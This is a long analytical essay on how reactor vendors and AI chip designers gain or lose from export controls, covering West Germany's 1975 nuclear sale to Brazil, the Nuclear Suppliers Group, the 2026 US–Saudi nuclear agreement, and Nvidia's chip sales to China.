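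Many West Germans suspected that American concern about bombs was partly a cover for the interests of American reactor makers, and the offer gives that suspicion some support. The concern was real, as the blocked Bechtel and Westinghouse packages show. But under Rubin's terms, American companies would have supplied reactors that Brazil had promised to buy from KWU. Even if Bonn didn't know about the mission, its suspicion was more reasonable than American officials admitted.

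In February 1977 Hermes met Warren Christopher, Carter's deputy secretary of state, in Washington. The Americans proposed guaranteeing Brazil's supply of enriched uranium so that it would not need its own plants. Hermes questioned whether anyone could rely on the guarantee after the recent delays in American deliveries. He also objected that it would compete with Urenco's planned sale of the first fuel loads. Christopher warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if the blueprints went to Brazil without further consultation.

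The next month Schmidt gave Secretary of State Cyrus Vance figures on the jobs West Germany would lose, and told him "for me personally, this aspect is extraordinarily important." In their talks in Bonn on 31 March he also said he would lose face before parliament and German industry if he did not honour the agreement. He ordered the blueprints sent before Carter's 7 April statement on nuclear policy. In June Bonn gave up further exports of reprocessing technology but kept the Brazilian contract.

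Hilfrich blames much of the American failure on Carter's methods, especially the public demands, which turned a trade dispute into a question of national pride. Schmidt's behavior partly supports this, since he had been fairly flexible in private in November 1976, before the press reported the pressure on him. But Ford had already tried quiet methods, when national pride was less of an obstacle, and they had not stopped the sale either.

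### Did the company drive the state?

Bandarra, working mainly from Brazilian and German archives, identifies three West German interests in the deal. The first was to strengthen the governing coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats. Schmidt had become chancellor in May 1974 after a spy scandal brought down Willy Brandt, and he needed an economic recovery to keep the unions' support. The second was to win the nuclear industry a larger share of the world market. The third was to make the jet-nozzle process commercially viable, which Becker's team could not do without building on a large scale. Bandarra argues that the 1954 agreements restoring West German sovereignty prevented the country from building on that scale at home. This third interest developed only after centrifuges had been ruled out, so it helps explain what the deal included but not why West Germany sought one.

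The coalition's interest is hard to separate from the industry's, because the recovery Schmidt wanted depended on export orders like this one. Even the government's estimate of new jobs may have come from people who worked in the industry. Bandarra writes that the government expected more than 100,000 new hires over fifteen years, but cites a 1977 letter to the federal president from the Kerntechnische Gesellschaft, a society of nuclear engineers. If ministers did rely on the industry for their estimate, they had little independent means of judging how refusing the sale would affect jobs.

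According to the historian William Gray, whose argument Bandarra summarises, the economics ministry and the research and technology ministry wanted to transfer more technology to Brazil, while the Foreign Office wanted tighter restrictions because it worried about proliferation. But in Hilfrich's account, the Foreign Office was itself divided. Within it, the trade section, which Hermes had long headed, supported the agreement most strongly, while the political section was sceptical.

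The strongest internal opponent was Hellmuth Roth, the Foreign Office's ambassador for disarmament. In February 1975 he wrote a memorandum that raised the same doubts about safeguards as the Americans, but the draft that went to the cabinet followed Hermes's recommendation. Roth tried again before the signing, calling the belief that the deal served non-proliferation a "self-delusion". Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, wrote on the document that there should be consultations. They never took place, and in November officials filed the memorandum as no longer urgent.

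KWU had little need to overcome government resistance, because the official who negotiated for West Germany already regarded the company's order as a national interest, and two ministries agreed with him. The company did work to win business in Brazil, where Siemens hired a former deputy foreign minister to run its subsidiary in the late 1960s. But the West German government also had its own reasons to pursue the deal. According to a German weekly that Gall quotes, the government had spent DM 15 billion of tax money on nuclear research and wanted a return. It also wanted uranium and, after the oil shock of 1973, a strong nuclear industry for the country's own power supply.

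The jet nozzle is the best evidence that the company did not simply use the state. The enrichment process came from a publicly funded laboratory, and KWU's business was reactors. If only KWU's interests had mattered, Bonn could have pressed Brazil much harder to take reactors with guaranteed fuel. But historians have worked mostly from government files, which record far more of what officials said on the industry's behalf than of what KWU's managers asked for. The company may therefore have had more influence than those files suggest.

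The same industry had earlier supported one control, the NPT, because the treaty protected exports. In 1969 the trade magazine *Atomwirtschaft* argued that delaying signing would harm German competitiveness much more than signing would, because a country outside the treaty might have trouble importing materials and making cooperation agreements. The treaty also promises its members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. West Germany ratified it in May 1975, eight weeks before the Brazilian signing, and one Social Democratic member of parliament argued that joining would have been pointless if the treaty did not allow such a sale. The industry had no such reason to welcome a ban on exporting the technology that was winning it a contract.

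### What became of the deal

Of the eight planned reactors, only Angra 2 is running. Brazil connected it to the grid in 2000, after 24 years of construction. Construction never began on six others, according to DW's *Controversial German-Brazilian nuclear agreement turns 50* (2025). The last, Angra 3, is unfinished, and work on it has been stalled since 2015. *Brazil Throws a Lifeline to Its Stalled Angra 3 Nuclear Plant* (Santos, 2026) reports that Brazil's energy council backed a pause in the project's debt payments in July. In October, Brazil's federal auditors set ministers a 240-day deadline for choosing between completing the reactor and giving it up, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Audit Court Gives Angra 3 240 Days* (2026).

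The agreement declined for reasons other than American pressure. Hilfrich attributes the decline largely to Brazil's financial difficulties, which had effectively halted the agreement by the end of the 1970s. Bandarra dates the slowdown to the 1980s and adds that both governments' priorities changed.

The jet-nozzle process never proved commercially viable. German officials had defended it as safe to export, and Hermes argued that its inefficiency would make it hard to misuse. South Africa, which had also received the technology from West Germany, later adapted it to produce weapons-grade uranium. Brazil, still without a full fuel cycle, began a separate nuclear programme in 1978. In 1989, after this "parallel" programme had officially come to light, critics accused Brazil of misusing German technology, although the programme's budget and organisation were separate from those of the civilian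 programme.

The agreement was still in force on its fiftieth anniversary in June 2025, two years after Germany had closed its last nuclear power plants. Either side can end it only at five-year intervals. German ministries considered giving notice before a deadline in November 2024, but the government collapsed that month. The Social Democrats' energy spokeswoman said in 2025 that the new coalition's programme included replacing the agreement with cooperation on renewable energy.

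### Did KWU's bet pay?

KWU won the contract but received only a small part of the business. At Gall's rough figure of $1 billion a reactor, two reactors were a quarter of the full programme, and work on those two took decades. The company had also hoped that the Brazilian deal would bring similar orders from other countries. Bonn had called the agreement a model for trade with developing countries and was negotiating a comparable one with Iran, but it quietly dropped those plans after June 1977.

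KWU's losses were limited, though, because it had risked little of its own money. The West German government carried the entire financial risk of the loans for the first two plants and paid 80% of the German geologists' exploration costs in Brazil. KWU was short of cash in 1975 and expecting idle capacity, so even two reactors on these terms were probably better than none. The government made a worse bargain, taking on the credit risk and two years of conflict with its main ally to protect a DM 12 billion order, most of which never materialized.

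It is also uncertain whether Brazil would have bought the reactors without the sensitive technology. West Germany insisted throughout that Brazil would not. Brazil's interest in a moratorium in late 1976 suggests that by then its government might have accepted reactors and guaranteed fuel and postponed the sensitive technology. But its foreign minister told President Ernesto Geisel that relying on American uranium would leave Brazil in a "permanent position of dependence". West Germany and the United States could have tested Brazil's position in 1975 by both offering reactors without the technology, but neither did, as each feared that the other would take the order.

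## How did France and West Germany come to accept common export limits, and did the limits hold?

West Germany and France both took part in talks in London on whether suppliers should export enrichment and reprocessing plants at all. At the time, West Germany was completing its sale to Brazil, and France had contracts to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. By mid-1977 both governments had given up new exports of reprocessing plants. There is little sign that companies that sold reactors asked for a common ban, although it had an obvious attraction for them.

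### Two French companies, two products

France's reprocessing plants and its reactors came from different firms. SGN, an engineering subsidiary of the Saint-Gobain group, designed reprocessing plants. Framatome built reactors under a Westinghouse licence.

South Korea ordered a pilot reprocessing plant from the French firm SGN in April 1975. The pressure for the deal came from the South Korean government, whose president, Park Chung-hee, was secretly pursuing a bomb. American officials warned that going ahead would endanger the loan for South Korea's next American reactor and even the military alliance. Canada, which was negotiating its own reactor sale to South Korea, also objected. France refused to break the contract but did not try to stop South Korea from cancelling it in January 1976. France kept South Korea as a customer, and in the early 1980s South Korea began building two Framatome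 reactors at Ulchin.

Pakistan's contract with SGN, signed in October 1974, was for a much larger plant. The country had one small power reactor and hardly any fuel to reprocess, but its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, wanted a way to build nuclear weapons. In August 1976 Henry Kissinger offered him combat aircraft if he gave up the plant, and Bhutto refused. France stood by the contract for another year, then proposed changing the design so that the plant would produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium, which is less useful for weapons than pure plutonium. Pakistan's new military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, refused. France stopped work in the summer of 1978, after SGN had handed over most of the drawings.

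The United States could make South Korea cancel its contract because American troops defended the country. Pakistan had less to lose, so its contract ended only when the seller withdrew.

Framatome was winning reactor orders without offering enrichment or reprocessing plants. In 1976 it sold two reactors to South Africa, beating a consortium that included General Electric, and it also had an order for two in Iran. Iran got a stake in an enrichment plant in France, with a right to a tenth of the output, instead of a plant of its own. In Brazil, Framatome lost the order to a German offer that included enrichment. Framatome could therefore often sell reactors without adding such plants to the deal, whereas the plants were SGN's main product.

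### What a ban could save a reactor vendor

A customer with several possible suppliers can push each of them to improve its offer. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that this competition largely explains how nuclear weapons have spread. In this account, sellers want market share above all, and they loosen terms of use as well as cut prices to get it. A buyer doesn't need to hold an auction, because even a lone bidder knows the buyer could turn to another supplier.

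Gheorghe shows how quickly a buyer's options multiply by calculating that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose 210 different groups of four to compete against one another (10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210). Real reactor buyers had far fewer options. Brazil had three serious bidders, which make only three possible pairs, but it needed only one bidder willing to sell enrichment.

This competition can leave the vendors worse off too. Suppose two vendors are bidding for a reactor order that would earn the winner $100 million in profit. Adding a reprocessing plant to the offer would cost the winner $20 million, and if both vendors make the same offer, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one vendor's expected profit, using invented figures.

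| Expected profit, $ million | Rival offers reactors only | Rival adds the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor offers reactors only | 50 | 0 |
| Vendor adds the plant | 80 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, the vendor earns more by adding the plant. The same is true for the rival, so both add it and each can expect 40. If both were banned from adding it, each could expect 50.

KWU was in a different position in 1975. Its competitors in Brazil were not offering enrichment, so it could expect 80, which a ban would have cut to 50. A ban would have helped KWU only if those competitors were about to match its offer, as some West German officials feared.

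Vendors could also gain from supplying the plant, which the example treats as a cost to them. The plant was all that SGN was selling, and in the Brazilian deal, the enrichment plant was partly a way to get Brazil to pay for developing a German process.

In 1975 American diplomats argued for restraint. Westinghouse stood to gain from a common ban, but it had first tried to match the German package. Krause (2005), in *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the West German position as conveniently combining national self-assertion with the business interests of KWU and the nuclear research centres. None of this suggests that vendors wanted governments to end a bidding war between them.

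Industry did clearly endorse export limits much later, in the United States. In *Testimony for the Record*, Fertel (2014) spoke for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body whose members include the reactor vendors. Fertel told the Senate that the industry supported efforts to limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, including through the suppliers' guidelines. But it opposed new conditions that buyers would not accept and "other supplier nations will not require". A company under stricter rules than its rivals would be expected to say this. The endorsement is weaker evidence about the 1970s, because by 2014 American vendors had long stopped hoping to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants.

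### The London talks

The Americans were in a hurry to hold the first suppliers' meeting because of West Germany's planned sale to Brazil. According to the U.S. Department of State telegram on the April talks in Bonn, the American delegation thought West Germany might delay the sale for an exploratory meeting later that month if invitations went out within days. The suppliers did meet in April, but West Germany went ahead with the sale anyway.

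Seven governments took part at first: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had not joined the NPT and did not want to look like a member of a cartel against developing countries. It joined the talks on the understanding that they would be confidential and would not affect contracts already signed. In January 1976 the seven exchanged letters accepting common guidelines. The group had grown to fifteen by the time it published them in early 1978.

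The guidelines required international safeguards on listed nuclear exports, a promise from the buyer not to use them for any explosive, and protection against theft. If a buyer built another enrichment or reprocessing plant of the same type within about twenty years, inspectors would treat it as a copy of the imported one and safeguard it too. West Germany had already obtained a similar clause from Brazil, so this rule put no new burden on KWU and made its competitors ask their buyers for the same terms.

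The guidelines called only for suppliers to exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants and to consider plants shared by several countries. Each government decided for itself what restraint meant. The United States had also wanted to require full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear material, but France and West Germany refused. Countries outside the NPT, such as Brazil and Pakistan, therefore remained eligible customers.

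France and West Germany made their real concessions in national statements. On 16 December 1976 France announced that it would authorise no new sales of reprocessing plants until further notice, and West Germany followed on 17 June 1977. Neither statement covered enrichment, and each left an existing contract in force, France's with Pakistan and West Germany's with Brazil.

Jacques Chirac, who had defended the Pakistani sale as prime minister, resigned in August 1976, and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing set up and chaired a council to oversee nuclear exports. France also had a commercial reason to limit exports of reprocessing plants. The state company Cogema was expanding its own plant at La Hague in Normandy, and in 1977 and 1978 it signed large contracts to reprocess used fuel from Japan, West Germany and other countries. Under the decision rule, this service was a profitable substitute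 for selling plants, and Cogema would lose a customer whenever a country built its own. The timing is consistent with this motive, though American pressure alone might have been enough.

West Germany had no comparable business to fall back on and much more to fear from Washington, since its reactors ran largely on American fuel. Krause emphasises the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made it almost impossible for anyone using American nuclear technology, licences or fuel to export enrichment or reprocessing. The law made West Germany's decision harder to reverse, but it cannot explain the decision itself, because it came nine months after the announcement.

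Gheorghe also sees the great powers as decisive. In this theory they are "thwarters" that hold suppliers together in a cartel, and they do this best when one power dominates or the leading powers are not bitter rivals. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and only two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, one more acquired them and one gave them up. The decline fits the theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the countries that most wanted the bomb, and could most easily build it, did so first.

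The theory rightly highlights the Soviet Union's part in the London talks, which an account of Western vendors easily leaves out. Its claim that smaller powers cannot restrain the market is less convincing, given Canada's part in the Korean case. *Market of Doom*, a later book by Gheorghe, lists Brazil among the latecomers constrained by supplier discipline. That discipline limited what Brazil eventually received, but not the deal it was able to sign in June 1975.

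### Iran, Iraq and the smaller exporters

On 4 July 1976, six months after the exchange of letters in London, West Germany signed a nuclear agreement with Iran that cleared the way for two KWU reactors. The published text mentioned neither enrichment nor reprocessing, but the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran* reports that a secret exchange of letters covered both. The Shah had used the prospect of huge orders to overcome Bonn's reluctance. In the secret letters, the two sides agreed that Iran might need enrichment and reprocessing plants once several power stations were running, and that "the German side is prepared to co-operate with Iran in these areas".

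The cooperation promised to Iran could not begin for ten years and required consultation first, so the Wilson Center slightly overstates the agreement when it concludes that Iran, like Brazil, got a full fuel cycle. Still, the agreement is good evidence that reactor orders could secure promises of sensitive technology even after the suppliers had agreed on restraint. The Iranian revolution ended the agreement in 1979.

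Krause writes that after the disputes of the 1970s, the West German government never again encouraged companies to export sensitive technology outside the Western world. The limit held, but it was not severely tested. New reactor projects became scarce after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, so suppliers had few large orders to win by offering sensitive technology as well. The suppliers did not meet as a group between the late 1970s and 1991.

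Weapons technology leaked from sources other than the reactor vendors. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, took centrifuge designs from the Dutch site of the Urenco consortium, and Pakistan then bought parts from many small European suppliers. In 1988 it emerged that a German company had supplied a chemical weapons factory in Libya. German firms were also heavily involved in Iraq's weapons programmes. Much of this trade was in dual-use goods, such as machine tools and pumps, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The 1978 guidelines did not list these goods, and the suppliers' club, which was built around a few reactor vendors, had little control over the hundreds of engineering firms involved.

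These scandals led Germany to tighten its export laws in 1989 and 1992. According to Krause, the laws became the strictest in Europe and made it a crime for Germans to help build such weapons anywhere in the world.

Strict national rules did not always stop a buyer from getting a reactor. In 1991 Iran asked Siemens, KWU's parent, to finish the power station at Bushehr that KWU had abandoned after the revolution. The German government was willing to talk but, under heavy American pressure, ruled out a licence. Iran turned to China and Russia, and Russia completed one of the reactors. The guidelines did not forbid this backfilling, because Iran was an NPT member under full-scope safeguards.

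In 2001 Siemens and Framatome, two of the rivals whose competition had worried Washington in 1975, merged their nuclear businesses into a new company, with the French side holding 66%. According to Krause, the merger let Siemens avoid restrictive German rules by exporting components through France.

### Full-scope safeguards and the exemption for India

West Germany began requiring full-scope safeguards for new exports in 1990 and France in 1991. In 1992 the whole Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the condition and agreed on a list of dual-use goods. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War had made both changes hard to oppose. By then the safeguards condition also cost vendors little business, since it ruled out only a few customers, chiefly India, Pakistan and Israel, and applied to every member of the group.

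Existing contracts were again exempt. Russia built two reactors in India under a 1988 Soviet agreement. China joined the group in 2004 and has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, and it says an earlier agreement covers them.

India was the only excluded customer with a large market. The United States began seeking an exemption for it in 2005, mainly to win a strategic partner against China. American business groups, led by the US-India Business Council, lobbied Congress for the deal and promised large export orders. French and Russian vendors wanted access just as much, and their governments supported the change. On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus that its members could sell to India without full-scope safeguards.

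The exemption applied to all suppliers, so the United States got no advantage from having done most of the diplomatic work. France signed its own cooperation agreement with India on 30 September, before the US Congress had finished approving the American one. Russia has since started building four more reactors there. No American company has sold India a reactor since 2008 (Arms Control Association, 2026), partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident.

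The exemption left the restraint on enrichment and reprocessing in place for India, and in 2011 the group made it stricter for everyone. A buyer must now normally have both full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol, which lets international inspectors look for activities a country has not declared.

### Saudi Arabia in 2026

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. American law requires such an agreement, known as a 123 agreement, before companies may export reactors. In some earlier agreements, the partner renounced enrichment and reprocessing, a promise that became known as the "gold standard". Only two of the 26 agreements now in force, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, meet that standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

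Saudi Arabia has made no such promise. The two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment makes sense. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5% and, after a second study, up to 20%. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under an agreement of this kind, and it has not yet committed to doing so. The agreement also does not require the Additional Protocol. Instead, international inspectors would get extra access only to sites involved in the cooperation with the United States.

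In return, Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "Qualified Suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. These are mostly companies with American licences or authorisations, although the two governments can add others. Press reports say that a confidential letter gives American suppliers some form of exclusivity. If so, the commercial clause also affects inspection, because the extra safeguards would not cover a Russian or Chinese plant. Menton therefore urges Congress to ask how long the exclusivity lasts and whether it depends on enrichment.

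*What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, presents scholars' differing views of the risk. One scholar finds the text "far more reassuring" than the early press reports, since Washington keeps an effective veto over enrichment. Another thinks the gap in inspections could be a fatal flaw. A third notes that transferring enrichment technology would go against the suppliers' guidelines unless Saudi Arabia accepted further conditions. The guidelines do allow other safeguards arrangements approved by the International Atomic Energy Agency while an Additional Protocol is pending, and Washington might try to use that clause. But Saudi Arabia has refused the protocol for years, so it is doubtful that one could be called pending.

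American vendors had asked for much less than this. In his 2014 testimony, Fertel argued that demanding the gold standard everywhere would send customers to Russia, France, Japan and South Korea. The Emirates' experience does not fully support either side of that argument. They accepted the gold standard in 2009 and then ordered reactors from a South Korean consortium, but American suppliers still earned more than $2 billion from the project.

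The bluntest lobbying over Saudi Arabia came from IP3, which assembled a consortium of American firms but did not make reactors itself. The House Oversight Committee's *Corporate and Foreign Interests Behind White House Push* (2019), a report by Democratic staff, found that IP3 had repeatedly pressed the first Trump administration to drop the gold standard. Industry executives said IP3 had called it a "total roadblock". But IP3's lobbying is weak evidence of what vendors wanted, because Westinghouse removed it from its own bidding group in 2018 and executives elsewhere in the industry distrusted it. The committee's Republicans issued their own report, summarised in the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Investigation Shows No Impropriety in Nuclear Energy Transfers to Saudi Arabia* (2019).

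In June 2026, six weeks before the signing, the Nuclear Energy Institute gave Congress a new list of what exporters needed. *Summary of Testimony* (Korsnick, 2026) listed cooperation agreements, faster export approvals, government finance and diplomatic support against state-backed Russian and Chinese competitors. It did not include permission to sell enrichment plants. The demand for enrichment came from Saudi Arabia, which has said since 2023 that it plans to develop the entire fuel cycle.

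Reactor vendors may have a reason to keep enrichment out of the deal, because a customer that makes its own fuel does not need to buy it. The Arms Control Association warns that American companies could lose lucrative fuel contracts this way. Russia's state company Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, which may help explain why Russia has not offered Saudi Arabia enrichment. KWU had no such interest in 1975, when the fuel for its reactors came mostly from the United States.

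Westinghouse is the American company most likely to benefit, but Saudi Arabia has not announced a reactor order. It had already invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two reactors. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will come into force later in December, although President Trump says cooperation also depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, which is not a condition in the text. The outcome also matters to other buyers such as the Emirates, whose own agreement allows them to seek a revision if the United States gives a neighbour better terms.

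## What do Nvidia and other AI chip designers gain or lose from export controls?

Kraftwerk Union fought for the Brazilian order in 1975 because it expected its factories to run short of work. Nvidia has had more orders than it could fill for much of the AI boom, so losing a customer should hurt it much less. Yet it has repeatedly designed chips for China and lobbied hard for permission to sell them. Its accounts suggest that it worries less about losing sales now than about a competitor that might grow in its absence.

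### What China is worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's annual and quarterly reports show how far its dependence on China has fallen since 2022. The China figures cover all products, including gaming chips, and are based on customers' billing addresses, so they exclude chips that Chinese companies used through buyers elsewhere.

| Period | Nvidia's revenue, $ billion | From China and Hong Kong, $ billion | Share |
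|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% |
| Nine months to October 2025 | 147.8 | 11.3 | 8% |

Nvidia's sales in China kept growing, apart from a dip in 2022 when demand for gaming chips also slumped, until the US government stopped sales of the H20, its main product for China, in April 2025. China's share of Nvidia's total sales fell because sales elsewhere grew faster.

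In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales of data-centre chips to China made up $2.4 billion of this, or about 2%, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that those shipments had stopped but did not explain why. Nvidia's revenue forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter includes none of these sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

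In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of a call with investors. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so sales of that size would bring in about $37.5 billion a year in gross profit. The $50 billion was nearly a quarter of the $215.9 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported for that fiscal year, but about 11% of annual revenue at the latest quarter's pace. The figure is also Nvidia's own estimate of a market it cannot enter, and it assumes that Chinese companies would be free to buy.

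The direct losses are easier to verify. When the government began requiring a licence for the H20, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had already agreed to buy, which cut its gross margin for the quarter by about ten percentage points. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) disclosed a further $0.4 billion charge on the more powerful H200, taken in the first half of the current fiscal year. Chip designers order wafers and memory many months ahead, so a sudden rule change costs them much more than one they expect.

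### Do withheld chips find other buyers?

The New York Fed study of export controls found that American suppliers redirected almost none of their lost sales to other buyers, but nearly all its data predate the AI boom. Nvidia's experience is a better guide to what happens when supply is short. Nvidia had trouble finding new buyers for finished chips, but probably much less trouble finding other uses for the capacity to make them.

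Nvidia had cut the H20's processing power to satisfy American rules, and customers outside China could buy better chips. In the quarter after the licence requirement took effect, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, a small part of what it had planned to sell in China.

Factory capacity is more flexible, because TSMC can use it for other designs. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the requirement stopped shipments. It sold none to China in the next quarter, but its data-centre revenue rose 5%, to $41.1 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. Excluding H20 sales from both quarters, that revenue rose about 17%.

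That growth does not prove that other buyers took China's place, since Nvidia might have grown faster if it had also kept selling to China. Whether they did depends on what was limiting Nvidia's sales. If memory or factory time was short, a chip for China used supplies that could have gone into a chip for someone else, and the control cost Nvidia little. If its other customers were short of electricity or money for new data centres, Nvidia had chips to spare and lost the Chinese sales without replacing them.

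Both kinds of shortage exist. In November 2025 Huang said that "cloud GPUs", the processors that cloud companies rent to customers, were "sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). VectorShift lists power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing among the constraints discussed on that month's earnings call. In August 2026 Nvidia again reported supply constraints, but it also warned that customers might lack the land, power and capital to install its products. It has since raised its commitments to buy future supply and capacity from $119 billion in the spring to $390 billion, which suggests that it expects to sell far more than it can make now.

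Nvidia, which has its own reasons to describe the shortage carefully, said in December 2025 that selling the H200 to China would not reduce supplies to American customers. That was reassuring in Washington, but it also implies that the Chinese sales would be extra, so a ban costs Nvidia all the profit from them. If the H200 does compete with American orders for memory and factory time, a ban costs Nvidia little, but its critics are right that selling to China would make American customers wait longer. The H200 probably competes with American orders to some extent, but that extent is changing. It competes for supplies with Blackwell, the generation after it, because the two use much the same manufacturing process and type of memory. It competes less with Vera Rubin, which is now replacing Blackwell and uses newer versions of both.

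### A new chip for each rule

After the A800, Nvidia slowed the links on its newer H100 in the same way and sold the result as the H800. The rewritten rule of October 2023 covered both chips and used two measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

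Nvidia's answer was the H20. It performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The licence requirement for a chip of this size began at a score of 2,400 or a density of 3.2, and the H20 was just under both. The H100, which Nvidia could no longer sell to China, scores about 15,800.

The new thresholds did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. A chip running a finished AI model often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was good at running large models, though poor for training them. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers.

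In April 2025 the government closed that gap too, telling Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had followed the published rules each time, so it had no legal reason to expect a penalty. But by building a product for one market, it had risked being left with stock it could not sell if the rules changed.

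Chinese regulators also objected to the weaker chips, which Nvidia sold in China because American law prevented it from selling better ones there. In September 2025 they published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them degraded products, and had therefore broken China's conditions for approving its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

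### Paying Washington for permission

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 if Nvidia paid the government 15% of the revenue from its Chinese sales. AMD, the other large American seller of AI chips, accepted the same terms for its MI308. The arrangement raised little money because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. By late October Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under its licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025), and the government's 15% of that would be $7.5 million.

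Trump raised the share to 25% when he agreed to H200 sales that December. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a direct cut of export revenue was legally doubtful. The H200 arrangement avoids the problem by taxing the chips as imports. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the licences require an inspection in the United States before they go to China, and they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. The inspection has a security purpose, but the tariff is probably at least as important a reason for the route.

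Nvidia says it has not been able to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. If an H200 sells for $20,000 and costs $5,000 to make, Nvidia would earn $15,000 without the tariff. A 25% tariff on the full price would take $5,000, a third of that profit. This gives Nvidia a reason to serve other customers first when it cannot serve everyone.

The tariff also gives the American government a financial interest in sales it is supposed to police. The sum is small, at most about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales in the last reported quarter, so it is unlikely to sway a licensing decision. The effect on other governments may matter more. The United States wants the Dutch and Japanese governments to make their firms give up sales to China for security reasons, which is harder to ask while it takes a percentage of an American firm's sales there.

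### Why the exact limit matters so much

Under the January 2026 rule, officials consider sales to China of chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, with bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X falls just within the limits, with a score of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's Blackwell chips score about 36,000, well over the processing limit. Exporters also may not send China more than half the volume they supply to American customers.

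An export limit on chip performance preserves Nvidia's sales in China only if the chips it allows are better than what Chinese companies can buy at home. By 2025 it was doubtful that Nvidia's H20 was better. Huawei's Ascend 910C had about five times the H20's raw processing power, and customers bought the H20 mainly for its memory and Nvidia's software. As Chinese chips catch up with the ones Nvidia is allowed to export, a fixed limit gradually comes to have the same effect as a ban.

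This is why Nvidia doesn't need controls abolished. A limit that stays about one generation behind its newest chips would suit it well. It could sell China a chip it has already paid to develop and that Huawei can't yet match, and keep the newest chips for the customers who pay most. The January rule came close to this. In the decision rule, the older chip is S, the profitable substitute, and the American government decides how good a substitute Nvidia may offer.

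### The argument for selling to China

Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee three principles on 3 December (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", that American customers should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, and that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are important to American innovation. He added that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

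Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and most have written it for Nvidia's, using the company's programming platform, CUDA. Each developer who uses CUDA adds tools and experience that make it more attractive to others. Moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting software, so few developers do it without a strong reason.

An export ban gives Chinese developers a reason to switch to Huawei's chips. They adapt their software to the chips, find faults and help to fix them, and their orders pay for Huawei's next design. Nvidia argued in August that its "effective foreclosure" from the Chinese market had helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers "to challenge us worldwide".

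Open models could spread this effect to other countries. Chinese companies publish some of the most widely used ones, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. If their developers tune them to run best on Huawei's chips, a company in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to use them has a reason to buy those chips. Nvidia has told investors that demand for its products could fall if such models run mainly on competitors' platforms. The United States would then lose sales and influence in countries that its controls do not target.

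Nvidia also argues that controls harm its business with customers who are still allowed to buy. A buyer in the Middle East who isn't sure of getting a licence next year, or support for installed chips, may choose a supplier whose government imposes fewer rules. West Germany offered Brazil an enrichment plant partly because Brazil had a similar worry about American reactor fuel. Nvidia's claim is plausible, but the company gives no figures for customers lost this way.

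### What Huawei can make and what Beijing allows

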